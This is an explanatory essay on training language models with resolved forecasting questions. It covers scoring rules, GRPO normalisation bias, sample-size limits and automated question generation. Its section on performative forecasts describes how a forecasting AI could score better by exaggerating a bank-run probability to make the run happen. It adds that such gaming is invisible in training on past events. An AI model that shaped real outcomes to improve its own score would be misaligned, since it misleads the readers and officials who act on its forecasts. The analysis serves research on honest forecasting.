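# Resolved Forecasting Questions as a Training Signal for Social and Political Judgment

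## What a resolved forecasting question is and why it could train social judgment

A forecasting question asks about a future event and has written rules for deciding the answer and a date by which the answer will be known. A typical example is whether a company will list its shares before November. People or computer programs respond with a probability. Once the outcome is known, an administrator applies the rules to settle the question, which is then called resolved. Since about 2022, AI researchers have used resolved questions to test language models, the systems behind chatbots, and more recently to train them. These questions appeal to researchers because politics and economics otherwise provide very few right answers for a model to learn from.

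A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests in seconds, but there is no comparable check for advice on sanctions or a budget. On 12 March 2026, the US Treasury issued a one-month licence for the sale of sanctioned Russian oil already aboard ships. Six days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published a brief titled *Russia Sanctions Relief Offers Moscow a Windfall, Little Relief to Energy Markets* (2026). The claim in that title may well be right, but confirming it would require knowing what oil prices and Russian revenues would have been without the licence, which nobody can observe.

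A narrower question from the same week did get an answer. Around 2,000 people on the forecasting website Metaculus had put probabilities on whether the United States would impose additional sanctions on Russia before 14 March 2026, and the site resolved the question "No".

### Training on answers a program can check

Language models first learn by imitation, continuing text that people wrote. Good demonstrations are scarce for hard problems, but the final answer may be easy to check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, builds on the fact that nobody has to demonstrate how to reach an answer if a program can grade it.

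This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A trainer gives the model a mathematics problem with a known answer and has it write, say, eight solutions. A program compares each final answer with the known one and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the text of the correct solutions more probable and the text of the incorrect ones less probable. The trainer repeats this for thousands of problems. One widely used algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each solution. If three of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.375, so before any rescaling each right solution counts +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375.

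If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies rare successes rather than noise as the main difficulty.

The trainer maximises E[verify(y, y\*)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). The first term is the average result of checking the model's answer y against the true answer y\*. The second is a penalty, with adjustable strength β, that grows as the model π drifts from its starting version π_ref. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the list of fields where answers can be checked includes mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions backed by a database, and games with a winner, but not politics.

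For most other tasks, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Training can then steer a model toward answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that when a program checks the answers instead, the only thing that can go wrong is that a solution passes a weak test without being correct. This slightly understates the problem, because checkable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality even when the check works perfectly, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out.

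In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei turned the pattern into a rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses the same idea to explain why models progress quickly in mathematics and code but lag on strategic tasks and tasks that combine knowledge of the world with common sense.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers discouraging evidence on whether progress in checkable fields spills over into the rest. In experiments on small open models, training with a verifier soon stopped improving open-ended answers, whatever prompts the researchers used. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model came close to matching verifier training even in mathematics, so Wei's rule is at best a tendency. However, other AI models graded the open-ended answers, so the grades measured the judges'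 preferences, which one would want to replace with a fact on a question about sanctions.

Forecasting questions offer such facts. In a passage reprinted by Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy named three conditions for a task a model can practise: the trainer must be able to start a fresh attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and reward each one automatically. A resolved question easily meets the third condition. It can also meet the first two, because the trainer only needs to reset the forecaster, not rerun the event. Training text that stops in mid-2024 does not include the outcome of a question from 2025, so a model trained on it can attempt that question as many times as the trainer likes, using only the information available beforehand, though new outcomes still arrive slowly.

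### The life of a question

An ordinary example is *Will event-ticketing exchange company StubHub trade publicly before 15 November 2025?* (2025). Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, opened the question on 18 April 2025, after reports that StubHub had delayed its stock-market listing because of turmoil in US share prices. The site added that any route to market would count, whether a conventional share offering, a direct listing or a merger with a shell company.

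Details like these can decide how a question resolves. The prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on events, both ran contracts on the big stock market listings of 2026. The data company Dune found that Kalshi's contracts settled on confirmation of the offering and Polymarket's on the first trade. These events are normally a day or two apart, but if a deadline falls between them, the two contracts can resolve differently. Some question writers leave almost nothing to interpretation. One example question in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) depended on whether Yahoo Finance, the only source that counted, would list a closing price of at least $230 for Tesla on 30 September 2024.

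Wording a question precisely can make the event it describes differ from the one people care about. Under the rules of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *When will a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict* (2025), a ceasefire had to cover all fighting between the two armies, and both governments had to declare it in effect. It did not have to last, so a truce that collapsed within days would have resolved the question the same way as one that ended the war.

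*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally. At time t, before the resolution date τ, the forecaster reports P(Z = 1 | I_t), the probability that the answer Z is yes, given the information I_t available at t.

StubHub went public two months before the question's deadline, and Good Judgment Open closed the question as "Yes" on 17 September 2025. The site's final crowd forecast was 49%. Only ten people had taken part, making fifteen forecasts in total. According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the crowd forecast is the mean of the most recent 40% of current forecasts, so the 49% probably came from about four people.

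The Brier score of a forecast is (f − o)², the squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). Brier's original formula, which some sites still use, summed the error over both answers, which doubles these figures. The log score is the natural logarithm of p, the probability given to the answer that came true, so higher is better and zero is perfect. Metaculus rescales it into a "baseline score", 100 × (1 + log₂ p), so that 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100.

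Suppose that Ana had put StubHub's chances at 80%, Ben at 30%, and Carl, who was sure that the listing was dead, at 1%.

| Forecaster | Probability of "yes" | Brier score | Log score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 | 67.8 |
| Site's crowd | 49% | 0.26 | −0.71 | −2.9 |
| Ben | 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 | −73.7 |
| Carl | 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 | −564.4 |

If StubHub had stayed private until the deadline, Ben's Brier score would have been 0.09 and Ana's 0.64. Carl's Brier score is about twice Ben's, but his log score is nearly four times as bad. A Brier score can never exceed 1, while Carl's log score would have been infinitely bad if he had forecast 0%.

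Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a Brier score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Exaggerating to 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30, and hedging to 50% worsens it to 0.25.

The timing of a forecast also matters, because a score is weak evidence of skill unless we know when the forecast was made. On Metaculus' *Will there be a bilateral ceasefire in the Russo-Ukraine conflict before 2026?* (2024), the community prediction, a median that favours recent forecasts, was 59% when 1,220 people had taken part and had fallen to 24% by the time 1,772 had. No qualifying ceasefire took effect before 2026, so the earlier prediction has a Brier score of 0.35 and the later one has a score of 0.06.

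### Calibration

One outcome cannot show that Ana's 80% was right. Over many questions, though, we can measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Here is an invented record of 160 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
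| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% |

This forecaster is well calibrated about unlikely events and overconfident about likely ones. On the 30 questions in the bottom row, the average Brier score is 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% every time, even though the forecaster favored the correct outcome on 21 of them. Forecasting 70% on each of these questions would have lowered the average to 0.21.

A forecaster can be well calibrated, however, without knowing anything about the individual questions. In the tournament that Metaculus ran for AI forecasters in the first quarter of 2025, 18.8% of the yes/no questions of one common type resolved "yes", so a program that gave 18.8% to every one of them would have been perfectly calibrated on that set. On the next quarter's questions, the same constant forecast would have earned a baseline score of 22.3, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict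 World Events*, a guest post from March 2026 written with the forecasting company Mantic. Such a program lacks sharpness, which means moving forecasts towards 0% or 100% where the evidence allows it. Xu and colleagues stress that proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness. Because the constant forecast already earns 22.3, that is a more sensible score for a model to beat on such questions than zero.

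### From human tournaments to language models

The psychologist Philip Tetlock brought this kind of scoring to politics. Starting in the 1980s, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. On average, the experts did worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

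A tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015 suggested that politics is not too chaotic to forecast. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named about the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Mellers and colleagues found in 2015, as the Hindustan Times recounts, that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Political forecasting therefore involves skill that can be measured with scores, which matters for training machines because a reward can only reinforce a skill that exists.

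The human tournaments also produced a small set of questions with known answers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive holds 200,901 forecasts from seven seasons but only 298 scored questions.

Researchers began testing language models on tournament questions in 2022, when Andy Zou and colleagues released Autocast, a set of past questions paired with news articles from before each resolution. The models were far less accurate than the human crowd, though larger models and relevant news both helped. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news, reasoned over it and combined several forecasts. It came close to the crowd's accuracy on selected questions, while GPT-4 without such help was far behind. Later that year Karger and colleagues compared models and people on 200 questions that were still open, and superforecasters clearly beat the best model. These results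 are now dated. In September 2026, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to humans and machines.

### Three separate claims

Most of those systems used general-purpose models that nobody had trained for forecasting. The case for training on resolved questions involves three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

Training on resolved questions works only if outcomes can teach a model to forecast better. Outcomes are noisier feedback than a check on a mathematical proof, which a correct proof always passes. A forecaster who rightly says 80% still takes a heavy penalty on one question in five. Much of the early gain may also come from learning that most proposed events do not happen. The Brier score helps because it grades every probability differently, so the attempts in a group seldom all get the same score, which is what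 stalls training in mathematics. Thinking Machines and Mantic used the Brier score as the reward on about 10,000 questions and found that groups of eight attempts were enough.

Researchers also need a reliable way to measure the improvement. They can test a model quickly on past events, but the results are invalid if the answers were in its training text or search results. Testing on open questions avoids this problem, but researchers have to wait months for the outcomes.

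The hardest claim to defend is that better forecasts amount to better judgment about policy. Suppose someone gave a 3% chance that the US would impose new sanctions on Russia before 14 March 2026, and it didn't. Their Brier score would be 0.0009, close to perfect. It would reflect a good reading of what Washington was about to do, which any adviser needs. But to advise the Treasury on whether to license Russian oil sales, an adviser also needs a causal forecast, the probability of an event if someone makes a given change, other things being equal. She would have to estimate how the licence would affect the oil price and Russia's war budget, then decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. Some of these estimates can become forecasting questions, with effort, but no later event would settle whether cheaper fuel was worth the extra revenue for the Kremlin.

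## Theory: what a scoring rule rewards and how much one outcome can teach

The proof that an honest report earns the best expected Brier score is short. Let q be the probability that an event happens and f the forecaster's report. She scores (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it does not, so her expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = f² − 2qf + q = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when f = q and positive otherwise. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.21 for a 70% event, and nobody can expect to score below it without better information. For a one-off event such as a ceasefire, q means the probability that the available evidence supports.

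The formula also gives the average penalty for an error, which is the square of its size. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 and an error of one point adds 0.0001, anywhere on the scale. The log score penalizes errors much more heavily near 0% and 100%. If a coup has a 1% chance and the forecaster says 0.1%, her error adds an average of 0.00008 under the Brier score and 0.014 under the log score. If she makes the same 0.9-point error at 50%, the Brier penalty is unchanged, but the log penalty falls to 0.00016.

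That favours the log score for rare disasters, but a single confident miss can bring an infinite penalty, and capping the penalty makes the score improper. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *ALPHABET* for a cap that treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Under this cap, a model that puts the chance of a coup at 0.05% scores very slightly better by reporting zero.

AlphaBet trains a language model to search the news and forecast the same event on several dates. The paper that introduces it splits the avoidable loss into an information gap and a reporting gap. Suppose the published evidence supports 90% on half of a batch of ceasefire questions and 50% on the other half. A model that never searches cannot tell the halves apart, so its best report is 70% on all of them. With that report it is perfectly calibrated and has no reporting gap, but it loses 0.04 per question to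 the information gap. If it reported 80% instead, it would lose another 0.01 to the reporting gap. Training rewards the model for closing either gap, but the reward is a single number, so the trainer cannot tell from it which gap is shrinking.

### How many outcomes it takes

An average score difference of 0.01 is hard to detect. For example, one forecaster might say 60% and another 70% for events whose true probability is 70%. The first forecaster's score is worse by 0.07 when an event happens (0.16 against 0.09) and better by 0.13 when it does not (0.36 against 0.49). The average difference is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. But the difference on any one question takes one of two values 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is about nine times the average difference.

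Averaging over n independent questions divides the noise by √n. The gap reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for calling a difference real, when n = 4 × 0.0084 / 0.01² = 336, where 0.0084 is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and 0.01 is the gap. Even with 336 questions, a test would detect the gap only about half the time, because the observed gap falls below the threshold as often as above it. An 80% chance of detection takes about 660 questions. After 100 questions, the forecaster who says 60% still has the better total about 12% of the time.

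For an error of size d, the requirement is 16q(1 − q)/d², so halving the error quadruples the number of questions.

| Error, when the truth is 70% | Average cost per question | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 84 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 336 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,344 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 8,400 |

The RAND archive's 298 scored questions would be slightly too few for the second row. Real comparisons run into the same limit. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 1,265 questions from Polymarket. One of its trained models scored 0.011 better than OpenAI's o1, which was significant at the 5% level, but another model's 0.010 advantage was not.

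A training algorithm works from the same noisy differences, though it can pool them. If a model is overconfident about everything, every question helps correct this, and a few hundred may be enough. A narrower error, such as misjudging how often threatened sanctions are imposed, can be corrected only by the questions that bear on it. If each question bore on just one such error, the 10,000 questions that Thinking Machines and Mantic used would provide enough evidence to correct about 30 separate ten-point errors.

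These numbers assume that the questions are independent, and political questions often aren't. In November 2024, Donald Trump won all seven of the main battleground states. A set with one question per state would have seven outcomes, but much the same national swing influenced all of them. If the score differences on m questions have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the questions carry as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the seven state questions count as about 1.2 independent questions.

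As m grows, this figure approaches 1/ρ and stops. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of questions about one war can be worth more than two independent questions. Someone who wants a stronger training signal therefore needs more wars, elections and budget fights, and gains little by writing a hundred questions about the current one. (The correlation between score differences can also be negative, if a forecaster is too high on one question and too low on a related one. Errors then partly cancel.)

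The same problem arises when a model forecasts one event repeatedly. Ye and colleagues tested their model on 797 forecasts about only 230 events. They proved that one outcome can properly score forecasts made on several dates, because the expected scores add up, and the proof does not require independent labels. But they resampled whole events to calculate their margins of error, which is right because the scores of forecasts that share an outcome are not independent.

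Extra attempts at the same question don't reduce that luck. A trainer who samples a thousand reports on whether a ceasefire will hold will learn very precisely which report scores best given what happened, but that report will always be 0% or 100%. If the evidence supported 70%, a report of 70% can score best only over many events. Turtel and colleagues trained their models on each question only once, in date order, because models trained repeatedly on old questions overfitted severely and in effect memorised future outcomes.

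### How a training method can spoil a proper score

The training algorithm GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then normally divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This keeps the size of the updates steady, but the score may no longer be proper after the division.

A group of two reports shows why. If the model produces two different reports on one question, their rewards, which are Brier scores with the sign reversed, lie equally far above and below their average, and the standard deviation equals that distance. Dividing by it always gives the better report an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the gap between their rewards. If the event has probability q, the higher report gets +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise, so its expected advantage is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. This is positive whenever q is above one half, however high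 the report already is, so training pushes reports up to 1, or down to 0 when q is below one half.

Here is the calculation for a 70% event when the two reports are 90% and 70%.

| Outcome | Reward for 90% | Reward for 70% | Advantage of 90%, undivided | Advantage of 90%, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.01 | −0.09 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | −0.81 | −0.49 | −0.16 | −1 |
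| Expected value | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the exaggerated report has a negative expected advantage, so training discourages it. In general, the undivided expected advantage of report a over report b is ½[(b − q)² − (a − q)²], which favours whichever report is closer to q, so the best report is again q. With the division, each rare large loss counts no more than each frequent small gain. The division does no comparable harm in mathematics, because the correct answer is the same every time and rescaling changes only how much weight a problem gets, not which answer is best.

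*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) derives the distortion for larger groups. When reports cluster above 50%, their scores vary more if the answer is "no" than if it is "yes". The division therefore shrinks the penalty for a "no" more than the reward for a "yes", which makes even higher reports look better.

They confirmed it in a simulation with 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly drawn probability. The "model" was a table of adjustable weights on reports from 1% to 99%. With the division, it learned to report 99% for every category with a probability above one half and 1% for every category below. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.239, against 0.002 without the division. Both versions favoured the correct side on 75% of questions, so counting correct picks would not have revealed the difference.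 The simulation used a log-score reward, but they found the same bias in the advantages when they calculated them with the Brier score. They also trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict the results of gene experiments, and its gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without.

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. They proved that subtracting the group average alone keeps the expected update pointing in the right direction and merely shrinks it by a factor of 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of attempts. If the algorithm also divides, then in large groups it trains the model toward a different set of probabilities,

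q̃(k) ∝ q(k) / (σ(k) + ε),

where q(k) is the probability that the evidence supports for answer k, σ(k) is the spread of the group's scores if k turns out to be correct, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The target stays correct only if all the spreads are equal.

For a yes/no question, the formula implies that the error compounds. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model's reports cluster tightly around 70%. Under the Brier score, with ε negligible, the target moves to about 84%. Once the reports reach 84%, the target rises to 93%, and once they reach 93%, it rises to 97%.

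When a question has more than two possible answers, the error can make a less likely answer the favourite instead of making the forecast overconfident. If three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a model's scores vary twice as much when the first candidate wins as when either of the others does, the distorted target is 33%, 40% and 27%, which makes the second candidate the favourite. The theorem covers a single update with the evidence held fixed, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that it describes a whole training run. In their own runs, the division made forecasts too extreme. The remedy is to leave out the division, as they and Turtel and colleagues did.

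The distortion also complicates one of the most direct tests of how much a model can learn from a single outcome. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. Levy rewarded one copy of a small model for coming close to the answer itself, a second for coming close to a simulated "yes" or "no" drawn with that probability, and a third only for writing in the required format. After 512 examples, the first copy gave the exact answer about 75% of the time and the third about 67.5%. The second averaged about 65% over repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

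Levy concluded that noise from single outcomes usually does active harm. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a shortfall of just one standard deviation against the format-only copy, but the advantage of knowing the true probabilities is about four standard deviations and hard to dismiss. In a later note, Levy added that these experiments had kept GRPO's division, which weakens them as evidence against training on outcomes. However, the division should push forecasts to the extremes, so it can't easily explain another failure in the thesis, in which models trained on real resolved questions settled on 50% for everything.

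In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, a model learned the right probabilities from outcomes alone, but each category had about 500 questions with the same underlying chance. Political events of one kind rarely number 500. Levy's most successful experiments used market prices as the target instead of outcomes. Prices are far less noisy, but a model trained on them learns to agree with the traders and gets no feedback from what happened.

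### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

The proof at the start of this section treats q as fixed, whatever the forecaster says. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, in a passage quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). The assumption fails when people act on a forecast. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

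*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. An announced probability f leads to an actual probability of f − 1.5(f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9), so the two are equal only at 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points and treat them as the standard of honesty, since the forecaster still believes the number after publishing it.

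Working out the Brier score along this curve gives an unpleasant result.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

A forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain. She overstates the danger by five points, but her announcement makes the run nearly inevitable and therefore easy to forecast. A forecaster who wants a good score and understands her readers has reason to do this even if she doesn't want the bank to fail.

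This follows from the original formula. A small departure from honesty adds almost nothing to (f − q)², because a square is flat at its minimum. But if the forecast moves q, the same departure changes q(1 − q) in direct proportion, unless q is exactly one half. So a forecaster can nearly always improve her expected score by departing slightly from honesty. Suppose the honest report is 70% and each point she adds raises the event's probability by 0.2 points. Her best report is then about 77%, which raises the event's probability to about 71%.

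Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is the normal case. For every strictly proper score (one that only the true probability maximises), they found situations where the only honest report does not score best, even when the forecaster's influence is dampened. If that influence varies smoothly and has no special structure, then with probability one, the only honest reports that can be optimal are those that express complete certainty.

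They also showed that, under the Brier score, the error in a yes/no forecast is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the example above, this limit is 0.2 × 27 points, or about 5 points, and the optimal report reaches it. If the outcome's probability moves only a hundredth as much as the forecast, a forecaster can gain from an error of at most half a point. This covers the typical tournament question, since few people change their plans because of a forecasting website. In simulations with five possible answers and randomly drawn influences, many of them strong, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities.

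For yes/no questions, a score can be designed to make the error as small as desired if the prediction's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But the penalty for a misreport of a given size must then vary enormously along the probability scale, so a model trained with such a score might become precise near 67% but imprecise near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that with three or more answers, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier shown that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating events through their predictions. He also constructed a simple class of scores that discourages such manipulation in a model that includes audits.

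Training on past events also removes the incentive. A model that forecasts a 2025 bank run in 2026 cannot cause or prevent it, so its report does not change q. The original proof applies again, and honest reporting earns the highest expected reward. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the principle extends to repeated training, where a developer publishes forecasts, waits for the outcomes and retrains on them. If each round treats the outcomes as given, the forecasts settle at a fixed point under suitable conditions. On the bank curve, a forecaster who starts at 55% moves down to 10%, and one who starts at 65% moves up to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, even though the bank is much more likely to survive in the first case.

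Training on past events cannot favour a model that has learned to report what the evidence supports over one that has learned to report whatever will score best, because both make the same forecasts and earn the same rewards. They would differ only in use, once readers, traders or officials responded to their forecasts, which never happened in training. A good record on resolved questions would not reveal the difference, but a developer could look for it in a simulation where announcing a forecast affects events.

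The incentive also returns if a developer rewards a model on open questions, publishes its forecasts, and lets it take its own influence into account. It would be strongest when the forecast reaches someone with the power to act on it, which is also when a forecast is most useful. A finance minister who rescues a bank because a model predicted a run has changed the outcome that will score the model. If she uses its forecasts to choose among several rescue plans, the plans she rejects will never produce an outcome.

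## How training questions are made and how long their answers take

Training on past events also removes most of the wait for answers. A trainer can score a forecast immediately if the event has already happened but came after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

### The training window

Training questions can use events that happen between the model's knowledge cutoff and the start of training, except in any period reserved for testing. Suppose training starts at the end of June 2026, the cutoff is one year earlier, and the trainer reserves the last three months for tests, which leaves nine months. Each question must open after the cutoff, because the model's training data may already include what happened after an earlier date, and must reach its deadline before the test period begins. A three-month question can therefore open only in the first six months, and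 a one-year question does not fit.

| Time from forecast to deadline | Opening dates with a June 2025 cutoff | Opening dates with a December 2025 cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 month | 8 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | none |
| 6 months | 3 months | none |
| 1 year | none | none |

Switching to a newer model with a December cutoff shrinks the window from nine months to three. Any fixed set of questions therefore loses value over time, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. A developer can keep the longer window by staying with the older model, but then gives up whatever the newer one does better. Waiting doesn't lengthen the window for a developer who keeps up with new models. If each model's cutoff is about a year old when training starts, the window is always about a year, which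 is too short for a question about what a pension reform does in five years.

Including long questions because they resolved early biases the set. StubHub listed its shares two months before the deadline of the question described earlier, so a trainer who collected resolved questions that October would have found a "yes". If StubHub had stayed private, the question would still have been open and she would have missed it. Over many such questions, she would collect the early "yes" answers and none of the "no" answers, which arrive only at the deadline. To avoid this, she has to select questions by deadline rather than by resolution date.

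The start of the window can be uncertain as well. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and found no official cutoff for it. When they asked the models, the usual answers were October 2023 and June 2024. The only safe date was April 2025, when Alibaba released the weights, so they tested on events from May to August 2025. But their training questions go back to January 2024, so the model's original training data may include some of the answers. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the same family on forecasts dated July 2024 to January 2025. They state that all the events came after the model's cutoff, which is consistent with a June 2024 cutoff but hard to confirm. Their questions took a few days to several weeks to resolve.

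### From news article to training question

Training a forecasting model takes thousands of questions, and few people write them professionally. Prediction markets offer ready-made questions, but too few, and their coverage is uneven. Polymarket has many on cryptocurrency prices, Kalshi has many on sport, and US politics is overrepresented on all the sites. Chandak and colleagues therefore built a system that generates questions automatically to train their forecasting model, OpenForecaster.

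The training questions are based on 248,321 articles that CNN, Forbes, the Hindustan Times and two other outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. The articles came from an archive of monthly snapshots, which, unlike a live search engine, does not change later. A language model drafted three questions per article, each with background, resolution rules, a date and a short answer copied from the text. In one sample, the question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

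The forecaster saw only articles from at least a month before the resolution date, which fixed the forecast date. A search program picked the five most relevant passages from these articles. Even news this old raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across the models tested.

A second language model checked the drafts, and most did not survive.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| First drafts | 744,963 |
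| Article clearly settles the question | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| No answer given away in the wording | 150,500 |
| Suitable type of answer (no numbers) | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the questions selected as the best contained their own answer somewhere in the text, even though the instructions forbade it. The checking model rewrote most of these. Removing questions with numerical answers then eliminated more than half of those left. Names are easier to grade than numbers, but this filter affects economics questions most, because inflation, unemployment and budget deficits are all numbers.

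When a question is written from the article that answers it, something must also have happened for a journalist to report. The Ukrainian question assumes that parliament will confirm somebody. A model can learn from it who tends to get appointed, but not how often an expected appointment doesn't happen.

Turtel and colleagues instead generated yes/no questions from the news available by a given date, then had a separate model read later news to find the answers. They discarded questions that this model could not answer with high confidence. This makes the answers more reliable, but it probably also removes questions whose answers governments dispute, such as whether a truce has held.

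Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, also worked forwards, but with questions about events that had not yet happened. Around the end of September 2025, their system wrote questions with answers due between 15 October and 31 December. It started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and used AI agents that could search the web. Without searching, the models wrote plausible but pointless questions, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its operator had already moved it to 2026. One agent proposed topics, another added exact rules, and others graded the results for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve them. The system kept only questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 of 14,073.

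### Errors in questions and answers

In January 2026, Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolve the questions. The copies disagreed on 131 questions, and for those an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also gave a verdict.

An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. Three needed annulling because the sources named in the rules had no data, and the automatic resolver had detected only one of them. It had also resolved two questions incorrectly, one as "yes" and one as "no". From these counts, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that the resolver gets 4.9% wrong (1.6% to 9.8%). Outside experts who rated 149 of the questions accepted about 75%, found 17% trivial or uninteresting, and judged 8% ambiguous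 or otherwise flawed.

The hand check took an average of 13 minutes per question. At that rate, checking OpenForecaster's 52,183 training questions would take more than 11,000 hours. Large training sets will therefore contain some wrong answers.

Random errors at this rate do little damage. If a resolver reverses 2% of answers at random, an event with probability q appears to happen with probability q + 0.02(1 − 2q). The apparent probability of a 50% event doesn't change, and that of a 1% event rises to about 3%. A model trained on these answers becomes slightly too cautious near 0% and 100%.

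But some of the errors Bosse and colleagues describe are systematic. To resolve a question as "no", an agent often has to establish that something did not happen. A lack of news reports is good evidence that the United States has not attacked Greenland, but poor evidence on whether the US Treasury's sanctions office added at least five Venezuela-related names to its list, a question the Gemini agents got wrong. If a resolver misses a fifth of such little-reported decisions, events that happen half the time appear to happen 40% of the time. The model would then learn that officials act less often than they do.

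Bad questions can also make a model worse. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered draft questions, its forecasts deteriorated. The forecasts improved when they used the same number of questions but removed those that gave away the answer, and improved further with only 10,000 fully filtered questions. The unfiltered drafts probably did harm because training on questions that contain their own answers rewards the model for spotting those answers, which doesn't help when nobody knows the answer yet.

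### Scoring before the answer arrives

The effects of a school reform can take ten years to appear, and careful filtering of questions doesn't shorten that wait. The simplest substitute is a related question that resolves sooner, such as whether the reform passes by December. The trainer then has to assume that whatever predicts the early event also predicts the later one. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) lists the lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes as one reason forecasting tournaments work poorly for studying existential risk.

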